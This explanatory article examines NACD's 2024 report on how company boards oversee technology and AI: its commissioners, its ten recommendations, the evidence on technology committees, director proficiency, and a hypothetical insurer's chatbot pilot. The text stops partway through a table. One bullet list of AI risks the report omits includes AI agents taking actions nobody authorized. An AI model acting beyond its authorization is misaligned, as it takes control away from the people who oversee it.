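# The NACD Blue Ribbon Commission Report "Technology Leadership in the Boardroom"

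## Why NACD appointed a technology commission in 2024, and who sat on it

*Technology Leadership in the Boardroom: Driving Trust and Value* is a report on how company boards should oversee technology. The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), a US membership body for company directors, released it on October 7, 2024. A commission of 24 people, most of them serving directors, worked for about six months and made ten recommendations. The spread of generative AI (AI, such as ChatGPT, that produces text, images, code or other content) was one reason NACD appointed the commission, although the report covers technology of every kind.

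### Boards, committees and NACD

A company's board of directors oversees the managers who run it. The board appoints the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and answers to the shareholders. NACD's *Fit for the Future* (2019), an earlier commission report, describes the board's role as "oversight and direction, not day-to-day management". In *Technology Leadership in the Boardroom*, Kenny and Denzel (2024), the cochairs of the 2024 commission, apply the same division to technology. Management carries out the technology plan and the strategy behind it, and brings critical decisions to the board.

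Directors do this work part-time. NACD reported that in 2019 most boards met six to eight times a year, and the average public company director spent 245 hours a year on each company. Directors also spent nearly twice as long on papers from management as on relevant information from outside. A diligent board can therefore still know little about a technology that management has not raised.

Boards do much of their detailed work in standing committees, which are permanent subgroups with charters that set out their responsibilities. Boards generally have three. The audit committee oversees financial reporting and controls, the compensation committee handles execut pay, and the nominating and governance committee finds and evaluates directors and manages the board's own arrangements. Technology doesn't fit naturally into any of them, but the audit committee has taken on a good deal of it. KPMG's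 *Oversight of data-related risks* (2024) reports that 72 percent of respondents to the accounting firm's 2023 survey said their audit committee had significant responsibility for cybersecurity, and 53 percent said the same of data governance.

NACD, founded in 1977, trains, certifies and surveys directors. It says its network includes over 24,000 individuals and 1,750 boards. Its guidance is voluntary. Directors' legal duties come from company law, and listed companies must also follow stock exchange rules. *AI in the Boardroom*, by the lawyers Bafus, Bell and Grasso, explains that directors may be personally liable for sustained or systematic failures of oversight under the Caremark doctrine, a line of Delaware court decisions. The paper applies this doctrine to AI where AI is a critical risk to the business.

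Any influence the reports have comes through persuasion. Kenny and Denzel write that earlier reports helped set the standard for board practice and that investors and policymakers have used them, but they give no examples. This is NACD's own view of its work.

### The earlier reports

For about three decades, NACD has appointed a Blue Ribbon Commission each year to write guidance on one boardroom problem. NACD's 2019 report lists 26 titles in the series, on topics such as executive pay, CEO succession and audit committees. None of the titles mentions technology, though the reports had gradually begun to cover it.

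In October 2018, NACD released *Adaptive Governance*, a commission report on "disruptive risks", meaning risks with a significant, severe and often sudden effect on a company's revenue, profitability, competitive position or reputation (NACD, 2018). In a poll that March, nearly half of directors said their board's tendency to concentrate on known risks was a significant obstacle to understanding unfamiliar ones. Fewer than 20 percent were very or extremely confident that management could deal with them. The cochairs' letter in the report lists advanced and emerging technologies among the sources of disruptive risk.

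A more direct forerunner came in August 2019, from NACD staff and the professional services firm Marsh & McLennan. Van der Oord, Mezeu and colleagues (2019), in *Governing Digital Transformation and Emerging Technologies*, set out five principles for boards:

- treat emerging technology as a matter of strategy;
- set continuous learning goals for directors;
- align the board's structure and composition with the growing importance of technology;
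- demand frequent, forward-looking reports;
- check periodically whether the company's leaders, talent and culture are ready for technological change.

Under the third principle, they warned of audit committees that had become the "kitchen junk drawer" for every new risk, and of committee charters that did not mention technology. They advised boards to consider a technology committee, a temporary committee or an outside advisory board. The guide already had a fact sheet on AI, which listed safety, accountability and transparency as governance problems. In the accompanying survey, NACD and Marsh & McLennan (2019) found that 66 percent of directors expected their companies to be vulnerable to disruption from emerging technologies within a year. About 81 percent of boards prioritized discussing cybersecurity with management, but only about half focused on longer-term subjects such as digital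 transformation.

*Fit for the Future*, which NACD published that September, was about board leaders (the independent chair or lead director and the committee chairs), but it repeatedly discussed technology. One member of its commission said that many directors were uncomfortable discussing emerging technologies and tended to defer to others, which could amount to abandoning their responsibility.

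A fair amount of the 2024 report carries over from the 2019 principles, including strategy, directors' learning, board structure and better reporting. The readiness of leaders and staff also returns, now as part of strategy. The clearest additions are a defined role for the board in overseeing data, a review of which technology decisions management must bring to the board, and a link between the use of technology and the company's values. NACD also gave the subject a full commission in 2024, which it had not done for the 2019 guide.

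### From April to October 2024

NACD (2024) announced the commission on April 16, 2024, less than a year and a half after the launch of ChatGPT. It cited the emergence of disruptive technologies "like generative artificial intelligence" as one reason. The members were to spend six months developing best practices and a toolkit. Their topics included how boards can encourage innovation, how to balance technological and traditional expertise among directors, and how the relationship between the board and management should change.

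NACD's announcement justified the commission with a survey of directors about their priorities for 2024. In the survey, 58 percent rated better oversight of digital transformation as important or very important, and 45 percent rated better oversight of strategy development and execution as very important. NACD presented these figures as evidence of demand for guidance, and they are, but they don't measure how well boards were doing the job.

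Two later figures are more relevant to that question. When the report came out at NACD's annual Directors Summit, NACD (2024) cited a survey of public companies in which only 34 percent of directors said that board and management were "strongly aligned" on the company's vulnerability to transformative technologies. The other 66 percent may include many who saw moderate agreement. Kenny and Denzel report in a footnote that 12 percent of respondents, from public and private companies, had assigned the board clearly defined roles in technology oversight within the past 12 months. In the main text, they take this to mean that few boards have such roles. But a board that had assigned them two years earlier might well have answered no, so the figure probably understates how many had done so.

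The report itself names six "drivers" that make the subject urgent. NACD's *Technology Leadership in the Boardroom* (2024), a two-page public overview, lists them:

- several technologies are advancing at once, which raises the stakes;
- companies have less time to set and carry out strategy;
- competitive advantages are shifting;
- innovation is outpacing the experience of board members;
- concern about the trustworthy use of technology and data is growing;
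- regulation is an uneven patchwork.

The argument is largely commercial, with trust and regulation coming at the end. NACD's *The Case and Call for Action* (2024), the report's opening chapter, says generative AI "stands out today" and cites a McKinsey estimate that it could produce up to $4.4 trillion in value a year. The chapter also predicts that change will speed up as technologies, notably generative AI, improve on their own. Kenny went further at the report's release, saying that "the biggest technology risk now is failing to adopt emerging technology". He also described boards having to balance pressing management to innovate quickly with protecting the trust of customers and shareholders.

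Denzel and Kenny (2024), in *Letter from the Cochairs*, compare the launch of ChatGPT to a "Big Bang moment", but say that the report "does not fixate on Generative AI (the issue du jour)" and looks at all transformative technologies. The recommendations reflect this broad scope. In the version on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, generative AI appears only in a list of 13 technologies for directors to watch, alongside directed energy and space technologies.

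### The 24 members

NACD's *Meet the 2024 Blue Ribbon Commission* (2024) lists all the members with selected affiliations, a few of which had changed since April. The members are grouped below by main role.

| Group | Members and selected affiliations |
|---|---|
| Cochairs | Nora Denzel (lead independent director, AMD); David Kenny (chair, Best Buy; executive chair, Nielsen) |
| Other company directors | Tracey Doi (Pentair, Quest Diagnostics); Nicholas Donofrio (Quantexa, SecurityScorecard); Deborah Dunie (Axient); Dorlisa Flur (Sally Beauty); Diane Hessan (Brightcove); Gina Loften (Thoughtworks, TIAA); Ryan McManus (Nortech Systems); Larry Quinlan (ServiceNow, Booking Holdings); Rima Qureshi (Mastercard, Loblaw); Casey Santos (Omnicom); Leroy Williams (Molson Coors); Laurie Yoler (Church & Dwight) |
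| Investor | Glenn Booraem (Vanguard) |
| Academics | Tarun Khanna (Harvard Business School); Daniel Dobrygowski (Columbia University, World Economic Forum) |
| Retired US Air Force generals | Greg Touhill (CERT Division, Carnegie Mellon University); Suzanne Vautrinot (Wells Fargo, CSX) |
| Advisers to boards | Claudia Allen (KPMG); Holly Gregory (Sidley Austin); Jannice Koors (Pearl Meyer); Margot McShane (Russell Reynolds) |
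| NACD | Peter Gleason (president and chief executive) |

NACD's membership page says the commissioners serve on "more than 50 boards", while its October 7 release says they represent "more than 70". NACD may have counted differently each time, for instance by including nonprofit or advisory boards in only one total, but it doesn't break down either number.

Eleven of the 24 members list a position with NACD, on its national board, on its staff or in a regional chapter. Donofrio, Gleason, Gregory and Koors had sat on both the 2018 and 2019 commissions, and Denzel had sat on the 2018 one. This overlap may help to explain why the report repeats so much of the earlier advice.

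Judging by their affiliations, the commissioners' experience relevant to AI came mainly from running, buying and securing technology at large companies. Denzel had been a senior technology executive at Intuit, HPE and IBM, and was lead independent director of AMD, which makes chips that run AI models. Kenny had led the internet company Akamai and The Weather Company. Santos was a former chief information officer, and Touhill directed a center for cybersecurity research. Dobrygowski, who headed governance and trust at the World Economic Forum, brought some background in the ethics of technology. The report takes its definition of "digital trust" from a Forum publication.

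No member is listed as a machine-learning researcher, a specialist in AI safety or AI model testing, or an executive or director of a leading generative AI developer such as OpenAI. The list gives only current posts, so members may have had relevant experience that it leaves out. Still, the recommendations contain much useful advice on how boards work but nothing specific on how AI systems fail, roughly as one would expect from this membership.

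### The advisory firms

The four firms in the table each supplied a commissioner. NACD's *Toolkit for Action* (2024) describes them as "NACD partners" that also helped to prepare the practical tools accompanying the report. All four do business with boards. KPMG sells audit, tax and consulting services, and its Board Leadership Center runs programs for directors. Sidley Austin is a law firm whose work includes advising on corporate governance. Pearl Meyer advises on the pay of executives and directors, and Russell Reynolds recruits directors and chief executives.

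NACD already had relationships with these firms. Sidley (2022) called itself a "long-term strategic partner" of NACD when Gregory advised an earlier commission. According to NACD's *Risk Committee Blueprint* (2023), KPMG led the working group on audit committees for a set of NACD guides issued that year, and Pearl Meyer led the one on compensation committees. In 2024 KPMG contributed a set of questions for directors on overseeing data.

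NACD's April announcement said commissioners took part "not as representatives of any organization", and there is no sign that any firm dictated a recommendation. But the report encourages boards to consider outside experts, third-party evaluations, new criteria for recruiting directors and executive pay tied to technology. In most of these areas, at least one of the commissioners' firms sells services, which is relevant to directors weighing the advice to bring in outside help.

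### What the public can read

Only NACD members can access the full report and its toolkit. Full-board membership costs $14,500 a year, according to NACD's *Your Board Governs as One. Now It Can Grow as One*. Non-members had more access to earlier reports. The Conference Board's *On Governance* noted that anyone who registered could download the 2018 report for free, and in 2019 NACD made the core report public and kept only the toolkit for members.

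Outsiders can read the 2024 report's two-page overview, its list of commissioners, and the opening passages of the cochairs' letter and the case for action. Some of the tools also have a public introduction. The page for NACD's *Set Up for Success* (2024), on writing a charter for a technology committee, shows a paragraph of survey data and then a login notice. The most useful public source is Kenny and Denzel's post on the Harvard forum, dated October 8, 2024, which sets out all ten recommendations at length and quotes unnamed commissioners. The press release from the day before lists the same ten in a slightly different order, so a recommendation's number can depend on the version.

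## What the report asked boards to change in oversight, and how that applies to AI

The commission grouped its ten recommendations under three headings. Oversight covers the board's processes and committees. Insight covers what directors know about technology and what management reports to them. Foresight covers testing the assumptions behind the company's plans and making time to discuss the future. The table follows the numbering in the Harvard text.

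| Heading | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Oversight | 1. Align technology use with the company's purpose and values |
| Oversight | 2. Upgrade board structures for technology |
| Oversight | 3. Define the board's role in overseeing data |
| Oversight | 4. Define which technology decisions belong to the board and which to management |
| Insight | 5. Establish and maintain directors' technology proficiency |
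| Insight | 6. Evaluate the proficiency of each director and of the board |
| Insight | 7. Get clear and suitable metrics |
| Foresight | 8. Treat technology as a core part of long-term strategy |
| Foresight | 9. Hold exploratory discussions with management |
| Foresight | 10. Design calendars and agendas that leave room for the future |

None of the report's ten recommendations is specific to AI. A board would apply the four on oversight in the same way to a chatbot, a warehouse robot or a new payroll system.

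### Values and trust

The aim of recommendation 1 is digital trust. Kenny and Denzel use the World Economic Forum's definition, which is people's expectation that digital technologies and the companies behind them will "protect all stakeholders' interests and uphold societal expectations and values". They want boards and managers to discuss digital trust before committing to a new technology, and to keep discussing it, because views of what is acceptable change. The board's main obligations are still to the company and its shareholders, but directors should also consider customers, employees and communities.

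The cochairs suggest eight questions. The main ones for management are:

- How do the company's values influence the technology it uses or develops?
- Does the company's risk management framework include the risk of losing customers' or the public's trust?
- What do customers, business partners and regulators expect?
- Is trust part of how the company designs, launches, updates and buys products?
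- How will the company balance revenue growth and efficiency with its values?

The others concern what the company tells investors and regulators, and the board's own role: which decisions about values it must hear about, which policies it will decide, and what information it needs.

For AI, these questions are most useful where the law allows practices that customers might resent, such as training a model on recordings of their calls. But the definition is based on what people expect, and people can be wrong. An applicant rejected by a biased hiring model will probably never learn why, so trust in the company may stay high. Directors who want to know whether a system deserves trust need test results as well as customer surveys. Recommendation 7 includes reporting on whether technology use is "measurably trustworthy", but it doesn't explain how to measure this.

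### Data

Recommendation 3 comes closer to AI, since companies train and run AI systems on data. Management first tells the board what strategic value it hopes to get from the company's data, from personnel records to customer transactions. The board then considers how to oversee it. Directors don't run data governance (the processes and lines of authority through which a company manages its data), but they check that it works. Kenny and Denzel give them four goals:

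- Alignment: the company's use of data supports its strategy and the business results it wants.
- Accountability: the people in charge of data answer for their decisions and for the value they create or lose.
- Transparency and ethics: the company is open about its data practices and holds them to its own ethical standards.
- Quality: the company sets standards for its data and meets them.

The audit committee's two main tasks are to review internal audit's data governance audit, which tracks controls and ethical use over time, and to review the risks of particular data projects, especially breaches and privacy problems. The full board may review the project risks instead. The board can ask management to expand existing board reports on security and privacy to cover how the company uses its data, who owns it and what opportunities it offers.

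Directors can also ask for a review of contracts to find out which business partners have access to data and whether to renegotiate the terms. This is perhaps the most practical step for AI, because a company that uses an outside AI service may be sending it customer records, and the contract may determine whether the supplier can keep them or train on them.

These steps deal more with what goes into an AI system than with what comes out. KPMG correctly warned boards that accurate AI output depends on the quality of the company's data. But a model can also invent an answer when the data is complete and correct, and a data audit could easily miss that error.

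### Committees

Under recommendation 2, the chair of the nominating and governance committee can lead a review of committee charters, so that every technology matter is assigned to a committee or to the full board. Kenny and Denzel want technology to be a "recurring, mandatory responsibility" of each standing committee, "where applicable". The full board always keeps responsibility for the overall technology strategy.

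A board may also choose to create a technology committee with its own charter, or a subcommittee of an existing committee for narrower matters such as a large investment or an acquisition. It may appoint an advisory board to inform directors and executives about emerging technology.

The cochairs think a separate committee is particularly useful when a company faces significant disruption or is undertaking a major digital transformation. The committee has time to go into detail, and having one shows investors and employees that the board is paying attention. Other directors can also learn from it. One commissioner described a board whose other members routinely chose to sit in on the committee's meetings. The committee's charter should require it to seek outside and forward-looking views.

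The published text has no test for how much disruption is enough and no advice on when to close a committee. *How Boards Can Enhance Technology Oversight to Unlock Potential* (Henderson, Smith and Edgerton, 2025), a study of large US companies by the accounting firm EY, found one board that had planned for closure. Its technology committee had a sunset clause that would dissolve it after it oversaw several technology integrations.

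### The dispute over technology committees

In 2018 Digital Directors Network, an association of technology executives and directors, went further and called on all US public company boards to add a technology and cybersecurity committee with at least one "Qualified Technology Expert". Its chief executive, Bob Zukis, compared the situation to the collapse of the energy company Enron, after which Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The network's statement describes that law as requiring a financial expert on every audit committee. Its *Petition for Rulemaking* (2025) more accurately describes the law as requiring companies to disclose whether they have one, which led them to appoint experts.

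The network's best argument, made by Zukis (2022) in *Digital and Cybersecurity Governance Around the World*, is that an audit committee will put financial reporting ahead of cybersecurity, and that its members are there for their financial knowledge. A dedicated committee can specialize, and the rest of the board knows whom to hold accountable. The drawback is that one committee may not know what another has learned, so boards often have a director sit on both. Zukis notes that NACD also advises against leaving cyber risk to the audit committee. KPMG, one of NACD's partners, told boards to be cautious about adding generative AI to that committee's work. The audit committee's data tasks in recommendation 3 are therefore somewhat at odds with advice from both organizations.

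The network trains and certifies technology executives for board seats, so it has an interest in the matter. Its position has softened. In 2022 Zukis proposed that national governance codes recommend a technology committee but let companies choose a different arrangement if they explain it, and wrote that "committee design is secondary" to active oversight. The 2025 petition to the US securities regulator is for a rule on disclosing directors' cybersecurity expertise and does not include a demand for a committee.

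The commission's members also included Tarun Khanna, an advocate of technology committees. In a footnote, Kenny and Denzel cite *Boards Need a New Approach to Technology* (Khanna, Beckerle and Sakkab, 2024), a *Harvard Business Review* article. Khanna and his coauthors argue that most boards treat technology defensively, as a matter of security and digitization, and miss larger opportunities. They want technology committees to "play offense" by scanning for useful advances, arguing for long-term investments and helping management develop them.

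Their best example is AES, an energy company where Khanna has been a director. Its committee followed battery technology for years, reviewed the company's battery-storage plan annually and advised on spinning off the business that became Fluence Energy. AES invested $25 million, made a sixfold return when it sold part of its stake in 2023, and still held more than $1 billion in shares. The committee also put other types of battery on a "monitor for now" list because it judged them too early for significant investment.

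This is a good account of what a committee can do, but directors chose these successes from companies they knew, and the article doesn't compare them with similar companies that had no committee. It also includes a less successful example from AES, whose chief executive wrote in a memo setting up the committee's work in 2012 that an earlier version of the committee had led the company too far from what it knew. Khanna and colleagues also accept that not every company needs a technology committee, so they disagree with the commission mostly in emphasis.

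A board may not need a separate technology committee if its existing arrangements already work. Henderson and colleagues describe an insurer whose board considered and rejected one. Its audit and risk committee oversaw technology risk, its finance and investment committee oversaw spending on digital transformation, and a third committee handled acquisitions. An industrial company's board dissolved its technology committee because technology had become important to every director. A new committee also takes time to coordinate and can be hard to close.

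The neglect of cybersecurity that worried the network in 2018 has largely gone, at least on paper. The network cited research showing that 36 percent of S&P 500 companies didn't mention board oversight of cybersecurity in their annual filings for shareholder meetings. By 2025, according to Henderson and colleagues, 92 percent listed cybersecurity among their committees' duties. Most assigned it to the audit committee, so Zukis's objection about workload and skills still applies.

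### Evidence on whether the committees work

The best study of technology committees, *Aligning the Stars* (Clark, Schnatterly and colleagues, 2025), examined innovation at 667 US public companies from 2004 to 2018, leaving out industries that do little research. When a company had a technology committee, it announced roughly 15 percent more new products two years later and 17 percent more three years later, but there was no clear difference in patents.

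The support is moderate. These results are statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level only in a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in one direction. A separate comparison with matched companies passed the stricter two-sided test and estimated a gain of about 0.8 new products a year. Having technology experts or senior executives on the committee made no clear difference by itself, and was associated with more new products only at companies that also spent heavily on research and development.

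Clark and colleagues excluded committees devoted solely to cybersecurity, so their study doesn't test that part of the network's case. *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches* (Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues, 2016) found that companies with technology committees were more likely to report a breach in a given year. That could mean that the committees fail to prevent breaches, that they help companies detect and disclose them, or that boards create the committees after an attack.

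Frank favors the last explanation in *Board technology expertise and data breaches*, a doctoral dissertation covering 70,606 company-years and 1,080 confirmed breaches. Most of the governance measures Frank examined were associated with more breaches, but cybersecurity committees were associated with fewer once Frank controlled for lasting differences between companies.

On this evidence, the commission was right to leave technology committees optional. These committees seem to help research-heavy companies bring products to market, and a committee that focuses on cybersecurity may reduce breaches. None of these studies measures how well a board oversees AI.

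### Who decides

Recommendation 4 covers how to divide decisions between the board and management. The cochairs see a gap here, noting that only 12 percent of survey respondents had clearly defined the board's role in the past year. They advise directors to begin by asking management which technologies the company uses to create value, why it adopted them, what the risks are, and whether managers understand them. The board then decides what it must approve, what it only needs to hear about, and how often management should report.

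Many boards require management to seek their approval for any project that costs more than a set amount. This works tolerably well for factories, where a high price usually means a large commitment, but badly for pilots of new technology. Kenny and Denzel point out that pilots often cost far less than the threshold, even when they raise strategic, legal or reputational questions. Software can also spread from a small trial to every customer with little extra spending, so the board may not hear of it until it is hard to withdraw.

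The report therefore suggests giving more weight to other criteria, many of them matters of judgment. For example, a hypothetical insurer plans a $300,000 pilot of a customer-service chatbot built on an outside developer's AI model. The chatbot will answer questions from 50,000 customers about what their policies cover. The board reviews spending above $10 million, so the directors would not normally see the pilot.

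| The report's criterion | The hypothetical chatbot |
|---|---|
| Accepted risk levels for data or technology | The developer would receive policy details and claims histories. The board has never set a limit on sharing them with an AI supplier. |
| Digital road map and timing | Management hopes to move most calls to the chatbot within two years, so the pilot is the first step in a much larger change. |
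| Trust of customers and employees | Customers may think they are dealing with a person. Call-center staff may expect to lose their jobs. |
| Effect on customers and business processes | A wrong answer could leave someone without cover. The company needs a way to correct mistakes and pass callers to staff. |
| New competitive threats | Two rivals already offer chatbots, which is a reason to avoid a long delay. |
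| New business models | None yet. This would change if the chatbot began to sell policies. |

The directors could reasonably let management approve this pilot, provided that the board hears of it before launch and first sets a limit on data sharing. They could also name the events that would bring the pilot back to the board, such as extending it to all customers, letting the chatbot settle claims, or a serious error. Under the money rule alone, the board would spend time on a routine $12 million office lease but would not discuss the chatbot.

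The criteria also have weaknesses. Kenny and Denzel give no cutoffs, so two boards could treat the same chatbot differently. A company with dozens of pilots could report more than a board that meets six to eight times a year can review. The managers who want a project may also judge whether it is important enough to report. And no threshold covers AI that enters a company outside a project, as when employees use a public chatbot for work or a supplier adds AI features to software the company already has.

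### General rules or rules for AI

There is a good case for rules that cover all technology, because directors have limited time and separate rules for each new invention would soon use it up. In the NACD article *Five Technologies Directors Should Prepare to Engage with in 2026*, Kirsch (2025) tells directors to be ready for quantum computing and robotics as well as AI. General rules also avoid arguments over what counts as AI, which is increasingly built into ordinary software. A board that asks how a product affects customers will get a useful answer whether or not the product is called AI.

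One reason for AI rules is that engineers don't write a language model's responses line by line, so they can't check them all in advance. The model can give a false answer in the same confident tone as a true one, and a supplier's update can change its behavior after the board has approved the model. There are also laws specific to AI, including the European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 and can apply to companies outside Europe.

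Some evidence suggests that general competence in technology is no longer enough. *Digitally Savvy Boards* (Weill, Woerner and colleagues, 2025) reports on MIT research that searched directors' biographies for signs of technology experience. Under the 2019 criteria, 72 percent of large US companies had a "digitally savvy" board in 2024, and these companies did no better financially than the rest. Under criteria updated for AI and other newer technologies, 26 percent qualified, and their average return on equity was 10.9 percentage points above that of their industries. This doesn't show that AI knowledge caused the better results, because successful companies may find it easier to recruit such directors.

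The published text of the ten recommendations covers privacy, data breaches and legal compliance, all of which matter for AI. It leaves out many other AI risks:

- biased decisions in hiring, lending or health care;
- invented or false answers;
- deepfakes, and phishing or hacking with the help of AI;
- AI monitoring of workers;
- AI agents that take actions nobody authorized;
- changes in a model's behavior after approval;
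- dependence on a few AI developers.

The toolkit for members may cover some of these. KPMG, which supplied part of that toolkit, addressed several in a 2024 paper. It advised companies to adopt a policy on responsible AI use and told boards to ask whether management has a complete, current inventory of the company's AI systems. It also referred them to the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency.

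A board could add these steps to the commission's general rules without replacing any of them. For the hypothetical insurer, the commission's criteria would bring the chatbot to the directors' attention, and an inventory would help them find any others. The directors would still need to think of asking how often the chatbot gave wrong answers in testing, because that question is in neither the ten recommendations nor KPMG's list.

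## What the report asked of directors' knowledge, reporting and strategy

Recommendations 5 and 6 concern the basic knowledge directors need to ask questions about technology. For example, directors need to know that a chatbot can give wrong answers before they can ask how often it does.

### What counts as proficiency

Recommendation 5 leaves each board to define technology proficiency for its own business. Kenny and Denzel give no single definition, because companies use different mixes of technology, but they list what to look for in a proficient director:

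- helps management make progress and doesn't get in its way;
- knows enough to ask about the second-, third- and fourth-order effects of a technology decision;
- keeps learning about technology;
- is curious about the projects that will create value for the company;
- notices how technology is changing the industry, including what it needs from workers.

For AI, asking about later effects is probably the most useful of these. At the hypothetical insurer, the chatbot first reduces the number of calls staff answer. The remaining calls are harder, because the chatbot has taken the easy ones. The company may then cut staff, and in a few years it may be unable to do without the chatbot, which would let the supplier raise its price.

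Most of the list describes attitudes, which are hard to test. Requiring directors to help management make progress is also odd, because their job includes stopping bad projects. For example, a director would be right to hold up a chatbot that nobody has tested, even though this gets in management's way.

The commissioners seem to have had different levels of proficiency in mind. One wanted a minimum standard for every director, while another described proficiency as proven experience of understanding technology and creating value with it. Many good directors with careers in law or finance couldn't show that experience, so a minimum for everyone would have to be lower.

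### The learning plan

The board chair or lead director works with the chair of the nominating and governance committee on a plan for the whole board. They start with the trends that affect the company's industry, choose the technologies that matter most to its strategy, and update that list as new technologies appear. Directors who no longer work as executives may need to catch up on basics such as e-commerce, and new directors get a detailed introduction to the company's own technology. One commissioner's board holds optional bimonthly webinars outside its meetings.

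Kenny and Denzel also want directors and executives to train together, so that they share a vocabulary and executives learn what directors find hard to follow. Directors can learn from vetted outside experts, an advisory board, the company's managers, accredited events or their own research. Nearly a quarter of directors in NACD's 2024 surveys said they had used an outside adviser or recruited a director with technology expertise to help the board stay proficient.

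Who teaches directors about technology affects what they learn. Managers know the company's systems best, but directors who learn about a chatbot only from the people who bought it may never hear what is wrong with it. NACD also stands to gain when boards decide they need more education.

### Evaluation and recruitment

Recommendation 6 is to make proficiency part of how boards evaluate and recruit directors. Kenny and Denzel mention two tools, a skills matrix and a 360 assessment. A skills matrix is a table showing which directors have which skills. One commissioner's board uses its matrix to assess technical proficiency and plan succession. In a 360 assessment, several people who work with a director, such as fellow directors and executives, give feedback on that director. Another commissioner's board hires an outside firm to run these assessments every other year and rotates the firms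 to prevent bias.

Russell Reynolds Associates' *Director Technology Proficiency Evaluation* (2024), a tool that accompanies the report, guides boards through setting proficiency bands, assessing each director and giving feedback. The first step is to decide who will lead the assessment. This choice matters because colleagues who don't understand the technology may mistake a director's confidence for knowledge, although they can tell whether the director prepares and asks questions.

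Kenny and Denzel compare technology proficiency to reading a balance sheet, which every director must be able to do. The comparison is fair about who needs to learn, since a board wouldn't leave the accounts to its one accountant, but it is less helpful on what directors need to learn. Balance sheets follow common rules, outside auditors check them, and a director who learned to read one 20 years ago can still do so. Reports on AI systems have no comparable format or audit, and knowledge of the technology goes out of date quickly.

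### One expert or the whole board

A board could instead recruit one person who already knows the subject, and Digital Directors Network had called for at least one qualified expert on each technology committee. But one commissioner remarked, "Get someone from Silicon Valley is not a solution," and Kenny and Denzel warn against relying on a designated expert. The other directors may leave that person to do a job that belongs to all of them, unfairly burdening the expert. A seat for technology could also set a precedent for other specialist seats, and a lone expert may not suit companies that now spread technology work across departments.

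*Board Oversight of AI*, by the lawyers Gesser, Juergens and colleagues (2026), makes much the same case about AI experts and adds some practical problems. Few people have both deep knowledge of AI and the qualifications to serve on a public company's board. Those who do may have investments in AI companies or business ties to suppliers. With an expert on the board, the other directors may also have less reason to learn about AI themselves. Even so, the lawyers don't want these problems to deter companies from appointing a good candidate.

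General education has limits too. Suppose the insurer's managers report that the chatbot answered 97 percent of test questions correctly. A director who has been to a few seminars might ask about the other 3 percent. Someone who has built such systems would also ask who wrote the questions, whether they resembled what customers ask, and whether the supplier has changed the model since the test. Any director can learn to ask these questions, but judging the answers is harder, particularly when managers reply in technical terms.

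A Private Directors Association (2023) paper on technologists and boards includes a warning that companies that see no need for a technologist with business sense "proceed at their own peril". A director fluent in technology can also help managers. In *The tech-forward boardroom*, a Deloitte paper by DiLorenzo, Abrash and colleagues, the chief information officer of Macy's advises technology leaders to find the most fluent director and ask how best to present to the board.

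Gesser and colleagues point out that directors can rely on other people's expertise. Delaware law protects directors from some claims when they rely in good faith on officers, employees and outside experts, provided that the company chose the experts with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the experts are competent to judge the matter. The advice can still be wrong, however. An expert hired by management may be slow to contradict management, so the board would do better to choose its own expert on a contested question.

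A middle way is to have several digitally savvy directors. MIT CISR, the research center behind the study of digitally savvy boards, counts a board as savvy only if it has at least three. Three directors can share the work and disagree with one another, which answers most of the commission's objections. But the center's results don't show that three is the right number.

Kenny and Denzel are right that one expert can't do the whole board's job. But at a company that uses AI to set premiums or approve loans, a basic standard for every director is unlikely to be enough. The board should also have a few members who can question a test result. Kenny and Denzel's advice to recruit directors who fill gaps in skills allows for this.

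### Whether outsiders can check the standard

A board that writes its own standard can fit it to the business, but it can also set the standard low. The published recommendations don't ask boards to disclose the standard or the results of their evaluations. Shareholders mostly have to rely on the company's annual filing for its shareholder meeting. Morrison (2026) describes a review of S&P 100 companies' filings, in which 87 percent of the companies presented directors' skills in a matrix or table and 61 percent disclosed their policies and practices on directors' continuing education.

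A mark in the technology column may be weak evidence of expertise. Directors typically pick their own skills from a list the company provides, and they may favor fashionable topics, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Board Practices and Composition* (2024). The label "AI experience" is just as loose. Examples from an EY analysis, reported by Corporate Compliance Insights (2025), ranged from running a company that was expanding its use of AI to completing a certification in AI ethics.

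Becher, Lowry and Wilson (2025), in *The Changing Landscape of Corporate Governance Disclosure*, looked for exaggeration in the skills matrices of S&P 1500 companies from 2011 to 2021. One test counted cases in which a director sat on two boards that both listed a skill, but only one company credited the director with it. They also looked for directors who were suddenly credited with a skill that their company lacked compared with its peers. By these measures, 9 to 10 percent of the yearly entries for individual directors looked exaggerated. Exaggeration was more common after poor results, and the voting adviser ISS, whose recommendations many funds follow, tended not to recognize it.

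The researchers, who studied skills of every kind, could trace only 62 percent of an average director's listed skills to the biography in the same filing. The other skills may be real, but an investor would struggle to confirm them.

So outsiders can sometimes see that a board claims technology skills, but they can't check whether its directors meet the board's own definition of those skills. It would help if the board published that definition, the training its directors completed and the name of the assessor. The board would also have to keep the definition current, because most of the boards that met the 2019 test used by Weill and colleagues failed the version updated for AI.

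### Metrics, and the warning about pilots

More than a third of directors in NACD's surveys said they received inadequate metrics for judging how technology affects the company's performance. Recommendation 7 asks boards and managers to improve them together. Kenny and Denzel distinguish several kinds:

- Progress measures follow the work against dated goals, such as the time left to launch.
- Financial measures cover one-time costs, continuing costs and how fast a project is using up its budget.
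- Capability reviews describe which technologies the company has adopted and how far it has come on its road map.
- Other reports cover the reliability of old systems and the quality of the data.

A board needs more than one kind of measure, because a project can finish on time and within budget and still leave the company unable to do anything new.

Directors also need to be able to compare one report with the next. DiLorenzo and colleagues suggest a single page that uses the same measures each time and compares them with figures from similar companies. They also suggest asking how much technology spending goes to running the business and how much to growing it. Kenny and Denzel add that boards should notice who presents. If only technology executives do, the chief executive may not be treating technology as a matter for the whole company.

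The commissioners were wary of demanding a specific return on investment from pilots. A pilot has costs from the first day and few customers, so an early calculation can make even a good idea look poor. Managers who expect to be judged on that figure may stop proposing anything uncertain. Kenny and Denzel suggest that management report instead on how it expects the project to create value, progress and setbacks against milestones, spending against the budget and projected returns, and any new opportunities found. They accept that many of these expectations will prove wrong, and want management to learn from the experiment and move on.

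The danger is that the people running a weak project can always report that they are learning something. One commissioner said that good research teams use milestones to decide whether a project should continue and get more money. It would also help to agree, before the pilot starts, what result would end it. Even with established technology, directors may not get a clear figure for returns. Six in ten executives in a Deloitte survey found it hard to quantify the benefits of individual technology investments.

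### What a board might ask to see about one AI system

Three months into its $300,000 chatbot pilot, the hypothetical insurer's board could ask for a one-page report along these lines.

| Subject | What the directors could ask to see |
|---|---|
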